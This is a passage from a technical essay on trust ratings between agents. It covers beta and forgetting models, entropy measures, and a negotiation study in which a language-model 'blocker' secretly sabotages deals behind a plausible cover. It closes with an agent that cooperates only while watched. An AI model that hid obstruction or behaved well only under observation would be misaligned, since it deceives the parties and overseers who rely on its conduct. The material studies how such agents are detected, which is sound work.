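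Jøsang's simpler measure, $(r+s)/(r+s+2)$, depends only on the amount of evidence, so it gives 0.83 for any record of ten outcomes. Wang and Singh's measure fits the evidence better, because ten good outcomes out of ten make any rate below 0.7 very unlikely, while five out of ten leave rates from about 0.25 to 0.75 plausible.

An agent that has failed ten times out of ten also has a certainty of 0.72, so high certainty doesn't imply good conduct. The main use of certainty is to keep an observer from relying on a high rating that is based on little evidence. The law firm could require a rating of at least 0.8 and a certainty of at least 0.6 before it sends anything sensitive. An agent with three good outcomes out of three would meet the rating requirement but not the certainty requirement.

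Neither the rating nor its certainty depends on the order of events. If an agent did well 100 times and then badly 100 times, its rating would be 0.5 with a certainty of 0.82, although the next outcome would probably be bad.

### Forgetting old evidence

The formula ignores order because, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the beta model gives each party a fixed probability of success. An observer can relax this assumption by multiplying both counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9, before adding each new outcome. An outcome from ten steps ago then has a weight of 0.35, and one from 20 steps ago has a weight of 0.12. However long the record gets, its total weight stays below 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, so the observer effectively remembers about ten outcomes.

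Suppose an agent does well 50 times and then starts to fail every time. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, its rating drops below 0.5 after seven failures. If the observer never forgets, this takes 51 failures.

But forgetting also loses good evidence about agents that haven't changed, as Cairn's fading ratings do. If an agent has a constant 90% success rate, an observer that never forgets will rate it within about 0.01 of 0.9 after a thousand outcomes. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the rating averages only 0.83, because the two imaginary outcomes keep their full weight, and it typically varies by about 0.06 either way. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time averages 0.88, so the observer can barely tell the two apart. Even an agent that always succeeds can't get a rating above 11/12 or a certainty above 0.72.

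The best forgetting factor depends on how often agents change, which an observer of strangers doesn't know. If a firm learns that an agent's maker has replaced the underlying model, it can do better than steady forgetting by discounting the old record at that moment and keeping everything that follows.

Wang and colleagues propose setting the factor from the data. Their method treats the observer's own record as another party's recommendation and scores how well it agrees with the newest outcomes. The score is 1 minus the typical distance between the old rate of good outcomes and the rates that the new batch makes plausible. Suppose 80% of past outcomes were good. If 40 of the next 50 are good, the score is 0.94, and if only 25 are good, it is 0.69. The factor, which is the share of old evidence to keep, is a running average of these scores that gives more weight to comparisons based on more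 certain evidence. An observer that keeps 94% at each step remembers about 17 batches, and one that keeps 69% remembers about three.

Wang and colleagues tested the self-tuning method on simulated service providers. It predicted the behaviour of a provider that was good 90% of the time better than any fixed forgetting factor did. Another provider behaved well and then turned bad halfway through, as a scam artist might. Fast forgetting with a fixed factor predicted this provider accurately, but left so little evidence that certainty was always low. No method could predict a provider that switched between good and bad every two steps, and the average error was about 0.5 for all of them. However, the self-tuning method reported low certainty for that provider, so a client would have reason to stay away.

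Another test of the self-tuning method used five Amazon sellers with between 60 and 452 pieces of feedback each. It rescaled the one-to-five ratings to run from 0 to 1 and predicted each rating from the earlier ones. The best fixed factor, 0.82, gave an average error of 0.35, and the self-tuning method gave 0.34. A difference of 0.01 across five sellers doesn't show that the method predicts better, but it does suggest that an observer can do about as well without knowing the best factor in advance. Both errors are large, since 0.25 on this scale is one point of Amazon's rating.

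### Five negotiators and a hidden blocker

The tests so far assume that someone can label each outcome good or bad. Labelling is harder when an agent wants to cause failure and knows that others are watching for it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* using TASMAN, a negotiation framework in which language models play five parties that meet repeatedly.

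In each game, the parties discuss a project, such as permits for local freight hubs. They must settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and the first deal to win four of the five votes becomes final. The game ends if no deal passes within 15 rounds. Each party has private scores for the options and a private minimum, which is what it receives if there is no deal.

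One party, the blocker, secretly does best if the others fail to agree. No possible deal meets its minimum, but it has a respectable cover identity and is instructed to keep its public words and votes consistent with that cover. The other four are honest. Some are deal-makers who accept most offers above their minimum, and others are hard bargainers who hold out for more. A hard bargainer's rejections can closely resemble the blocker's. Every game had at least seven deals that met all the honest parties' minimums and could pass without the blocker's vote.

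Sarker and colleagues carried out ten runs per condition, each consisting of 20 games with the same five parties. Every party began with a trust score of 0.5 for each of the others. After each game, it read the public transcript and updated its scores. The transcripts did not carry over to the next game, so each party kept only its scores.

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating:

- **Beta system.** The model counts positive and negative events for each counterpart, and ordinary code calculates the rating. Each game adds one unit of evidence, split between good and bad in proportion to the counts, and the forgetting factor is 0.9.
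- **Rubric.** The model calculates five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party's rejection helped to sink a deal that one more vote would have passed. It chooses how to weight them, and the new score is 70% old score and 30% new assessment.
- **Free judgement.** The model picks its own criteria and gives each party a score for the game. It then combines old and new in the same proportions as the rubric does.

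Most of the analysis covers Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, both with reasoning switched on. Two other reasoning models had little room to improve because they already reached agreement in over 94% of games without trust scores. The models without reasoning often accepted deals worth less than their own minimum.

A party detected the blocker if it gave the blocker a strictly lower score than everyone else. Random ranking would achieve this 25% of the time. In games with two hard bargainers and two deal-makers, all three methods reached between 82.5% and 100% by the fifth game. Average detection over all 20 games was:

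| Method | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Grok-4.1-Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 89.5–95.4% (both models) | 89.5–95.4% (both models) |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Free judgement | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |

The beta system never came first, but it was the only method that worked well for both models. It was also the steadiest for GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning, detecting the blocker at least 88% of the time, while the rubric fell to 54% and free judgement to 48%. It was less reliable for Grok-4.1-Fast without reasoning, where its detection rate fell to 74%.

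### Why the blocker kept an average rating

The beta system ranked the blocker last but did not give it a bad rating. Honest parties ended up between 0.75 and 0.80, while the blocker stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to everyone's starting rating of 0.5. The models' reports contained far less negative evidence about the blocker than positive evidence about the honest parties.

The counting rules explain much of this. The models had to count contradictions, such as raising a new objection without explanation after someone had answered the old one. Rejections and firm demands did not count as negative evidence by themselves, so a blocker that always had a plausible reason to vote no could obstruct game after game without adding much to its bad count. If a model found nothing to report in a game, that game added no evidence, and forgetting moved the rating back towards 0.5.

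A rating of 0.5 can thus mean that a party's record is evenly mixed or that nobody has recorded anything about it. The certainty measure separates these cases, but Sarker and colleagues gave the negotiators only the ratings, not the amount of evidence behind them. The result also depends on having honest parties for comparison. If the law firm dealt only with the blocker, that agent's rating of 0.45 would look like any stranger's.

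The models' own criteria had a similar weakness. Under free judgement, the models gave 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction, so an agent that always said no could earn trust for being consistent. When Grok received no advice on using the scores, its average trust in the blocker rose to 0.62. With advice, Grok's hard bargainers still gave the blocker an average of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from its deal-makers. The hard bargainers' private notes suggest that they often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability.

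Sarker and colleagues also recalculated the beta ratings with other forgetting factors. Averaged across models, detection was 86.5% with a factor of 0.5, 91.0% with 0.9, and 89.8% with no forgetting. These differences are small, as expected when the blocker has the same aim in every game. An agent that turned hostile after ten honest games would be a better test of forgetting.

### Good scores that negotiators didn't use

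Knowing who the blocker was did not by itself lead to more deals. Sarker and colleagues gave some negotiators only their scores, and gave others the scores along with instructions for using them. The instructions advised negotiators to take a bearable deal that trusted parties support, because it is probably close to the best available. They also pointed out that a deal survives only one rejection, so if the blocker's vote is already lost, everyone else has to accept. Grok's agreement rates were:

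| Condition | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Beta scores only | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| Rubric scores only | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| Free-judgement scores only | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Beta scores with instructions | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Rubric scores with instructions | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-judgement scores with instructions | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 36.5% | 49.0% |
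| Random scores, with instructions | 46.5% | 55.5% |

Giving negotiators scores without instructions never raised agreement significantly. Scores with instructions raised it by up to 23 points compared with negotiators that had no scores. Gemini gained much less, although its free judgement identified the blocker almost perfectly. Its agreement rate rose by at most 16 points, in games with one hard bargainer, and no method changed it significantly in games with two.

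The last two conditions in the table test whether the instructions alone could explain the gains. With every score fixed at 0.5, agreement fell 5 to 5.5 points below the rate without scores in three of the four combinations of model and game type. Random scores, redrawn before every game, changed agreement by −3 to +10 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Real scores did better than fixed scores in all 12 comparisons and better than random scores in 11. The instructions therefore seem to help mainly when the scores are informative. But the 23-point gain may overstate what that information contributed, because Grok's rate in the same games was 10 points higher with random scores than with no scores.

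Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of the scores the trust–agreement gap. It is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its current scores, under the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually reaches:

$$\Delta = \sup_{I'} \alpha(I') - \alpha(I)$$

Here $\alpha(I)$ is the probability of agreement under instructions $I$, and the supremum is over all instructions $I'$. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that improves the result shows that the gap is at least as large as the improvement. In the experiment, negotiators that had the instructions received the scores that Grok had formed without them. With beta scores and one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. The gap was therefore at least 30.5 points, and better use of the same scores would have prevented at least 47% of the failures. With two hard bargainers,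 agreement rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

Many games failed by a single vote. An honest party proposed a deal that was good enough for every honest party, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the blocker. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the blocker, but it recognised in its private reasoning that the blocker's rejection made its own vote decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

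An observer should therefore judge a rating separately from the decisions it leads to. A failed negotiation doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, and better ratings may make no difference until someone works out how to use them.

### How to judge an update

One test of a rating method is calibration, which means that agents rated at 0.8 go on to cooperate about 80% of the time. An observer can check this by grouping its past ratings by value and comparing the ratings in each group with how often those agents cooperated.

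Wang and colleagues measure error as the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which can reward overconfidence. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time. An observer who always forecasts 0.9 has an average error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while one who always forecasts 1.0 has an error of only 0.10. Averaging the squared differences corrects this, because the accurate forecast then has an error of 0.09 and the overconfident one 0.10.

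An observer who gives every agent the base rate is calibrated but can't tell the agents apart, so calibration isn't enough. Sarker and colleagues instead measured ranking, using the detection rates above and how often a party ranked an honest counterpart below the blocker. Their results don't show whether the scores were calibrated. A method can rank well with poorly calibrated scores, as the beta system did when it placed the blocker last at around 0.45. Such scores are good enough for choosing between known partners but not for deciding whether to deal with a single stranger.

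Ranking errors also affect honest agents. With the rubric, Gemini ranked an honest party below the blocker in about 10% of comparisons. The rubric records rejections and failed proposals but not the reasons for them, so an honest party with demanding clients can score badly. Honest parties were less likely to accept offers from proposers they distrusted. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on offers from distrusted proposers were on the blocker's offers, and most of the rest were on offers from honest hard bargainers.

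The harm from such errors depends on how common hostile agents are. Suppose a method flags 90% of hostile agents and 10% of honest ones. If one agent in four is hostile, as among each honest party's counterparts in these games, three in four flagged agents will be hostile. If only five agents in 100 are hostile, the method will flag 4.5 hostile agents and 9.5 honest ones on average, so about two in three flagged agents will be honest. A law firm in that position should use a flag as a reason to read the agent's record, especially to check why it refused.

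## Measuring predictability and how much has been learned

An observer that keeps a rating up to date also has to decide when it has watched for long enough. Entropy and relative entropy can help, but the observer first has to separate uncertainty about the agent's type from uncertainty about its next action. It can know the type for certain and still not know what the agent will do next, because even the running example's cooperative type refuses one time in ten. The entropy of the agent's next action (action entropy) measures how unpredictable the agent is. The entropy of the observer's probabilities for the types (belief entropy) measures how unsure the observer is about the agent's type. Relative entropy between the types measures how fast the observer can tell them apart by watching the agent act.

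### A predictable agent may be uncooperative

The cooperative type has an action entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, and the uncooperative type has 1 bit. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which actions they belong to, so low entropy is not a sign of cooperation. An agent that refuses 90% of the time also has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that always refuses has an entropy of zero, the same as one that always cooperates.

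Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. If an agent alternates between cooperating and refusing, an observer who only counts its acts has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one, which noticing the pattern would remove. In the running example, an observer who gives each type a probability of 0.5 expects cooperation with probability 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The types' own randomness accounts for 0.73 bits of this, the average of their entropies of 0.47 and 1. Learning the agent's type would remove only the other 0.15 bits on average.

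### Good evidence can increase uncertainty

Belief entropy is a poor measure of how much an observer has learned, because it can rise as the observer learns. An observer who starts with a 0.1 probability that the agent is cooperative has a belief entropy of 0.47 bits. Four cooperative acts raise the probability to 0.54 and the entropy to almost 1 bit. After a fifth, the probability is 0.68 and the entropy is 0.91 bits. The entropy doesn't fall below its starting value until the eighth cooperative act in a row.

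The observer has learned something from those five acts, because they contradicted what it believed. The relative entropy of the new probabilities from the old ones captures this:

$$0.68 \log_2 \frac{0.68}{0.1} + 0.32 \log_2 \frac{0.32}{0.9} \approx 1.39 \text{ bits}$$

It is zero only if the probabilities haven't changed.

Debenham and Sierra's *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners* measures the information in a message by how far it reduces the entropy of the receiver's model of the sender. By that measure, the five cooperative acts would contain −0.44 bits. The paper's method for updating forecasts has a related problem. To stop uncertain observations from weakening an estimate, it accepts a new forecast only if it is further from ignorance than the old one. Suppose an observer gives an agent a 0.1 probability of keeping a promise, and a kept promise would raise this to 0.2. If ignorance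 means a probability of 0.5, the new forecast is closer to ignorance, so the observer discards it. The forecast for an agent with a bad record could then improve only as the observer gradually forgot that record.

An observer's uncertainty sometimes rises after an act, but the observer can't expect this in advance. Before the first act, the observer who starts at 0.1 gives cooperation a probability of 0.54. Cooperation would raise its belief entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.65, and a refusal would lower it to 0.15. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.42 bits, slightly less than the starting entropy.

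### Measures of trust based on entropy

Researchers have tried to turn predictability into a measure of trust, and they have to deal somehow with the agent that always refuses. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Information theoretic framework of trust modeling and evaluation for ad hoc networks*, do so with a minus sign. Ad hoc networks consist of devices that pass on each other's data without fixed equipment, and a malicious device may drop the data instead. If $p$ is the probability that a device will do what others rely on it to do, and $H(p)$ is the entropy in bits, trust is

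$$T = \begin{cases} 1 - H(p) & \text{if } p \geq 0.5 \\ H(p) - 1 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Reliable cooperation scores 1, behaviour as unpredictable as a coin flip scores 0, and reliable refusal scores −1. In simulations, Sun and colleagues' system detected malicious behaviour and significantly increased the amount of data that got through.

Their measure always rises with $p$, so it ranks agents in the same order as the probability itself and changes only the spacing between them. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.03 to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.47. Like the beta rating, it doesn't measure how much evidence there is, so the observer still needs a separate measure such as Wang and Singh's certainty.

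Sierra and Debenham (2005), in *An Information-Based model for Trust*, compare what an agent promised with what it delivered. One of their two measures is based on how widely the outcomes vary. If the agent promised $b$ and $P(b' \mid b)$ is the probability that it will deliver $b'$, trust is

$$T = 1 + \frac{1}{B^*} \sum_{b' \in B^+} P(b' \mid b) \log P(b' \mid b)$$

Here $B^+$ is the set of outcomes the observer prefers to the promised one, and $B^*$ is the logarithm of their number, or 1 if there is only one. Sierra and Debenham write that trust is 0 if the agent systematically delivers something the observer does not prefer to what it promised. But their printed formula gives 1 in that case, because every preferred outcome has a probability of zero and, by the usual convention, adds nothing to the sum.

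The formula can also penalise an agent for doing better than it promised. Suppose an agent promises to deliver a contract by eight, but delivers it at six half the time and at seven the other half. If those are the only two outcomes the observer prefers, the agent's trust score is 0. Sierra and Debenham recommend this measure for cases where any departure from the agreement is unwelcome, but even then it shouldn't give the highest score to an agent that never delivers.

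Their other measure is safer because it uses the observer's preferences as a standard for comparison:

$$T = 1 - \sum_{b' \in B^+} P(b') \log \frac{P(b')}{P(b' \mid b)}$$

Here $P(b')$ is how acceptable the observer finds each outcome. If the agent never delivers an outcome the observer wants, the fraction becomes infinite and trust falls without limit.

Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues, in *The examination of an information-based approach to trust*, built an agent on this second measure. They compared the agent's expected conduct with an ideal distribution, but swapped the two distributions in the formula. The next table gives their version, in bits, for agents that cooperate at constant rates, compared with an ideal agent that cooperates 99% of the time.

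| Agent | Action entropy | Sun and colleagues | 1 − relative entropy from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Cooperates 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Cooperates 50% of the time | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Cooperates 10% of the time | 0.47 | −0.53 | −4.51 |
| Always refuses | 0 | −1 | −5.64 |

Both trust measures rank the agents correctly. The scores in the last column depend heavily on which ideal agent is chosen. If the ideal agent always cooperated, any agent that ever refused would score minus infinity.

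Some researchers apply relative entropy to what agents need instead of what they do. Yang and Parasuraman (2021), in *How Can Robots Trust Each Other For Better Cooperation?*, describe each rescue robot by its needs, such as safety and energy, and treat a small relative entropy between two robots' needs as high trust. Their simulations suggest that grouping robots this way works better than grouping them by battery level or distance. However, similar needs can lead to conflict. For example, two robots with flat batteries may compete for the only charger.

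### Trusting other appraisers

Harbers and colleagues tested their entropy-based agent in the ART test-bed, a simulated market in which agents value paintings. Each agent has more expertise in some periods of art than in others and can buy opinions from its rivals. Agents with more accurate valuations win more clients, but a seller can take payment for an opinion and send nothing. The entropy-based agent sorted the opinions it received into ten quality grades and kept a separate probability distribution for each seller and period. It began by trusting every agent and stopped dealing with any whose trust score fell below 0.5.

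One rival, Cheat, promised opinions and never sent them. Another, Naive, trusted everyone throughout. A third, Changing, behaved like Naive for ten rounds and then like Cheat. The entropy-based agent met Cheat and Naive together and Changing in separate games, with these average results:

| Rival | What the entropy-based agent used | Its clients | Rival's clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | Own experience | 26.4 | 24.5 |
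| Cheat | Own experience, with forgetting | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Cheat | Own experience and reputation, with forgetting | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Changing | Own experience | 6.6 | 33.4 |
| Changing | Own experience, with forgetting | 18.8 | 21.2 |

Forgetting nearly tripled the agent's share of clients when its rival turned bad, although the rival still finished ahead. Against Cheat, the differences were small, and the only significant one between versions of the agent was 25.0 versus 26.7 clients. Harbers and colleagues point out that useful reputation reports can't explain this difference, because all the reports came from Naive, which gave everyone the highest rating. In games with an agent that supplied useful reports, the version with all three kinds of information won 24.5 clients, compared with 22.7 for the version without reports and 21.1 for the version with reports but no experience of its own.

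Cheating remained profitable even when Cheat was recognised. Cheat ended with an average balance of about 46,000 to 48,000, compared with 40,000 to 41,500 for the entropy-based agent, because Cheat collected fees for opinions it never produced and bought none itself. Naive, which ended with about 14,000, kept paying Cheat.

These results suggest that the agent could learn whom to avoid, but they don't show that entropy was the reason. Every version of the agent used the same measure of trust, and none was tested against a simple method such as the beta rating. Harbers and colleagues, including Sierra and Debenham, acknowledge that they had to adapt the model to the test-bed and that the rival agents were simple.

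### Entropy and the amount of evidence

Under the beta method, more evidence can also increase entropy. In *Quantifying information content of recommendations*, Muller calculates the entropy of the agent's next outcome for each possible rate of good outcomes and averages the results. With no evidence, this average is 0.72 bits. After 100 good outcomes and 100 bad ones, it is 0.996 bits, because the observer has learned that the agent is about as unpredictable as a coin flip.

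The entropy of the rate has a similar problem. According to Muller's *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy*, seven good outcomes in a row provide 1.74 bits of information about the rate, compared with having no evidence. If the next outcome is bad, the total falls to 1.15 bits, because a wider range of rates becomes plausible.

Muller found an entropy measure that falls with every new outcome. Draw two rates, $x$ and $y$, at random from the observer's distribution and calculate the relative entropy between the outcomes they predict. After $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, the average over all such pairs, with natural logarithms, is

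$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[D(x \,\|\, y)\big] = \frac{1}{r+s+2}$$

The result depends only on the number of outcomes, so ten good outcomes out of ten and five out of ten both give 1/12. Subtracting Jøsang's simple measure of certainty from 1 and halving the difference gives exactly the same value. Muller calls the connection surprising and says his proof doesn't explain it.

The measure also works for beliefs that no pair of counts can describe. Suppose a source reports eight good outcomes and one bad one, and the observer thinks the source is honest with probability 2/3. Muller assumes that a lying source's report is random and carries no information. The observer's belief is therefore a mixture of a beta distribution and a flat one. On Muller's measure, this belief is as uncertain as if the observer had seen only 0.87 of an outcome itself, although the source reported nine.

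*Multinomial Agent's Trust Modeling Using Entropy of the Dirichlet Distribution* (Anisi and Analoui, 2011) keeps the entropy of the rates and extends it to more than two kinds of outcome, such as good, average and bad. Its uncertainty score is 0.44 after four good outcomes out of four and 0.76 after two out of four. Wang and Singh's certainty implies similar figures of 0.46 and 0.71. But before any evidence arrives, the formula gives 1 with two kinds of outcome and 0.5 with three, so scores based on different numbers of kinds aren't comparable.

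Muller treats it as a basic requirement that uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. Anisi and Analoui's measure fails this requirement, because a bad outcome after seven good ones raises the measured uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.45. The rise is a fault if the observer wants to know how much evidence it has, but not if it wants to know how precisely the evidence identifies the agent's rate, since a surprising outcome is a good reason to be less sure of that rate.

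### How long observation takes

The number of acts an observer needs depends on the relative entropy between the types, which is 0.53 bits per act for a cooperative agent in the running example. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes $\log_2 99$, or 6.63 bits, which is about 12 or 13 acts. An observer that starts with a probability of 0.01 that the agent is cooperative has odds of 1 to 99, so it needs twice as many bits, or about 25 acts.

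The number of acts changes greatly with the assumed behaviour of uncooperative agents:

| Uncooperative agents cooperate | Bits per act from a cooperative agent | Acts to reach 99:1 from 0.5 | Acts to reach 99:1 from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 2.54 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% of the time | 0.53 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 80% of the time | 0.05 | 125 | 250 |
| 90% of the time | 0 | never | never |

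The last row also describes an uncooperative agent that imitates a cooperative one while the observer is watching.

Individual cases vary widely around these averages. With the running example's rates and even starting odds, eight cooperative acts in a row bring the odds to 99 to 1, and 43% of cooperative agents would produce such a run. One refusal raises the total number of acts needed to 12, and two raise it to 16. The observer would have to plan for 23 acts for about 93% of cooperative agents to reach those odds.

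Relative entropy isn't symmetrical, so identifying an uncooperative agent takes a different number of acts than identifying a cooperative one. Each act by an uncooperative agent provides an average of 0.74 bits of evidence that it isn't cooperative, because half its acts are refusals and each refusal is strong evidence. Starting from even odds, an observer needs about nine acts on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 that such an agent is uncooperative.

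### Choosing the next test

An observer that can choose what to ask of an agent may be able to learn faster. Expected information gain is the amount by which a test will reduce the observer's belief entropy on average:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{type}) - \sum_o P(o)\, H(\text{type} \mid o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible results. Information theorists call this the mutual information between the type and the result. It is never negative.

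Suppose the law firm's program assigns a probability of 0.5 to the agent being cooperative and can send it either an ordinary contract or a long, tedious one. As in the running example, cooperative agents accept 90% of ordinary contracts and uncooperative agents accept 50%. For tedious contracts, the figures are 60% and 10%.

| Contract | Result | Chance of result | Probability of cooperative type | Belief entropy |
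|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accepts | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | Refuses | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Tedious | Accepts | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Tedious | Refuses | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Belief entropy starts at 1 bit. The ordinary contract reduces it to an average of 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.85 bits, a gain of 0.15 bits of information. The tedious contract reduces it to an average of 0.79 bits, a gain of 0.21. The tedious contract is therefore the better test, although a cooperative agent will refuse it 40% of the time.

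A test with an unpredictable result isn't necessarily informative. If both types would accept a contract half the time, the result has 1 bit of entropy, but the expected information gain about the agent's type is zero. Playing Ortega and Legg's slot machines by coin flip has the same drawback, because every machine then pays out at the same rate.

Expected information gain doesn't account for the cost of the test or how the observer will use the result. If the tedious contract puts twice as much at risk, the ordinary one provides more information for the same risk. But if the firm will hand over sensitive work only to agents rated at 0.8 or higher, the ordinary contract can't change its decision, because even acceptance raises the rating only to 0.64, whereas the tedious contract might.

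Some conduct is hard to test. The law firm can't see whether the agent leaks documents, but Debenham and Sierra suggest starting a false rumour and watching how it spreads. The firm could put an invented detail in a contract and look for it elsewhere. Suppose the detail would surface 5% of the time if the agent is uncooperative and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Finding it would divide the odds of cooperation by 50, but not finding it would multiply them by only 1.05. The expected gain is about 0.02 bits, because the detail usually won't surface. The test may still be worth running, because a leak could do far more damage than a refused contract.

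The agent also learns something about the observer from being tested. In Sierra and Debenham's model, every message reveals something about its sender, and a party that learns too little may leave the negotiation. They suggest giving the other side about as much information as it has just provided.

### A limit on the total forecasting error

An observer with a low prior for the true type will make poor forecasts at first, but there is a limit to how much these can cost in total. Let $\mu$ be the prior of the true type, $P(x)$ the probability that this type produces a sequence of acts $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability the observer gives to that sequence. The observer's forecast is a weighted average over the types. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, write this as

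$$Q(x) = \mu P(x) + (1-\mu)\tilde{P}(x)$$

where $\tilde{P}$ combines all the other types. The last term can't be negative, so $Q(x)$ is at least $\mu P(x)$. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \leq \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu}$$

The average of the left-hand side over the sequences the true type produces is the relative entropy between $P$ and $Q$. The logarithm of a sequence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its individual acts, so this relative entropy is also a sum:

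$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[D(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)\big] \leq \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu}$$

$P_t$ is the forecast of act $t$, given everything before it, by someone who knows the agent's type, and $Q_t$ is the observer's forecast given the same history. Each term is the observer's expected loss on that act from not knowing the type. The total never exceeds $-\log_2 \mu$, however long the interaction lasts. For a prior of $\mu = 0.01$, the bound is 6.64 bits.

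In the running example, an observer who starts with a probability of 0.01 that the agent is cooperative gives each early act a probability close to 0.5 of being cooperative. If the agent is in fact cooperative, the observer loses about 0.53 bits on each of these acts, and at that rate the loss would reach the budget of 6.64 bits after about 12.5 acts. The observer also needs about 12.5 acts, on average, to get from 0.01 to even odds, after which its forecasts improve quickly.

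The same bound on total loss also limits how often a forecast can be badly wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the observer loses at least 0.029 bits on each act for which its probability of cooperation is off by 0.1 or more, so the expected number of such acts is at most 230. The bound doesn't restrict when they happen. If two types behave alike for a thousand acts and then differ, the observer may make most of its errors after the thousandth act.

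The logarithm also keeps the loss small when the list of types is long. An observer that gives equal probability to 1,000 types loses at most 10 bits in total if one of them is true, and doubling the list adds only one bit to that limit. The loss can be much larger if the true type is missing from the list. The earlier agent cooperates 70% of the time and matches neither type, so the observer ends up losing about 0.12 bits per act, with no limit on the total.

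### How a small chance of commitment builds a reputation

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, used entropy to calculate what a reputation is worth to a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a firm that chooses high or low effort and faces a new customer in each period. The customer chooses a customised or a standard product without knowing how much effort the firm will make. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's:

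| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Within a single period, the firm always earns more from low effort. Customers who expect low effort buy the standard product, so the firm gets a payoff of 1. A customer buys the customised product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is at least one half.

Now suppose customers give a probability of 0.01 to the firm being a committed type, which always exerts high effort. An ordinary firm could copy this type. Suppose also that each customer sees what the firm did in earlier periods. A customer buys the standard product only if they give high effort a probability of one half or less. If the firm then exerts high effort anyway, the probability that it is the committed type at least doubles. This probability can double only six times, from 0.01 to 0.64, before another doubling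 would take it above 1, so at most six customers will buy the standard product from a firm that always exerts high effort.

In the worst case for the firm, those six come first. If it values each period's payoff at 99% of the previous one's, its average payoff from exerting high effort every time is at least $2 \times 0.99^6$, or 1.88. The firm can always choose this strategy, so no equilibrium can give it less. Customers end up forecasting high effort correctly, even if the firm is only copying the committed type for profit.

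The counting argument doesn't work when customers see only a noisy sign of effort, because an unlucky result can lower the firm's reputation. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a bound for this case in 1992 using more advanced mathematics, and Mailath and Samuelson present Gossner's relative-entropy argument as a simpler proof. Suppose high effort produces a good result 90% of the time and low effort 50%. A customer who thinks the chance of high effort is at most 50% puts the chance of a good result at no more than 70%. If the firm always exerts high effort, her forecast loses at least 0.17 bits. The total loss is still at most 6.64 bits, so on average no more than about 40 customers will buy the standard product.

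## When the agent may be behaving well because it is watched

If an uncooperative agent copies a cooperative one whenever it is watched, observing good behaviour doesn't help us tell which of the two we are dealing with. Both agents are equally likely to perform each act we observe, so the likelihood ratio is always 1.

An observer can include such an imitator in its list of types, but can't rule it out by watching. Suppose the law firm starts with a probability of 0.5 that the other company's agent is cooperative, 0.4 that it is openly uncooperative, and 0.1 that it is an imitator that cooperates 90% of the time while watched. After five cooperative acts in a row, the probability of a cooperative agent rises to 0.80 and that of an openly uncooperative one falls to 0.03. The probability of an imitator rises to 0.16, because an imitator is as likely as a cooperative agent to act this way while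 watched. However long the good conduct continues, the probability that the agent is cooperative can't rise above 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. An observer who had left the imitator off the list would become almost certain that the agent is cooperative.

### Why a selfish agent would behave well

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses a game in which both players know the fixed number of rounds. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 1, say 1.5, and the other gets less than 0, say −1.

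Suppose a selfish agent has ten rounds left with a partner who will cooperate until the agent first defects and never again. Defecting now would earn the agent 1.5 in total. Cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round would earn 10.5, so the agent does best to look cooperative for nine rounds.

It is less clear why the partner would go along with this. If both players know that both are selfish, they will both defect in the tenth and last round. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they will defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

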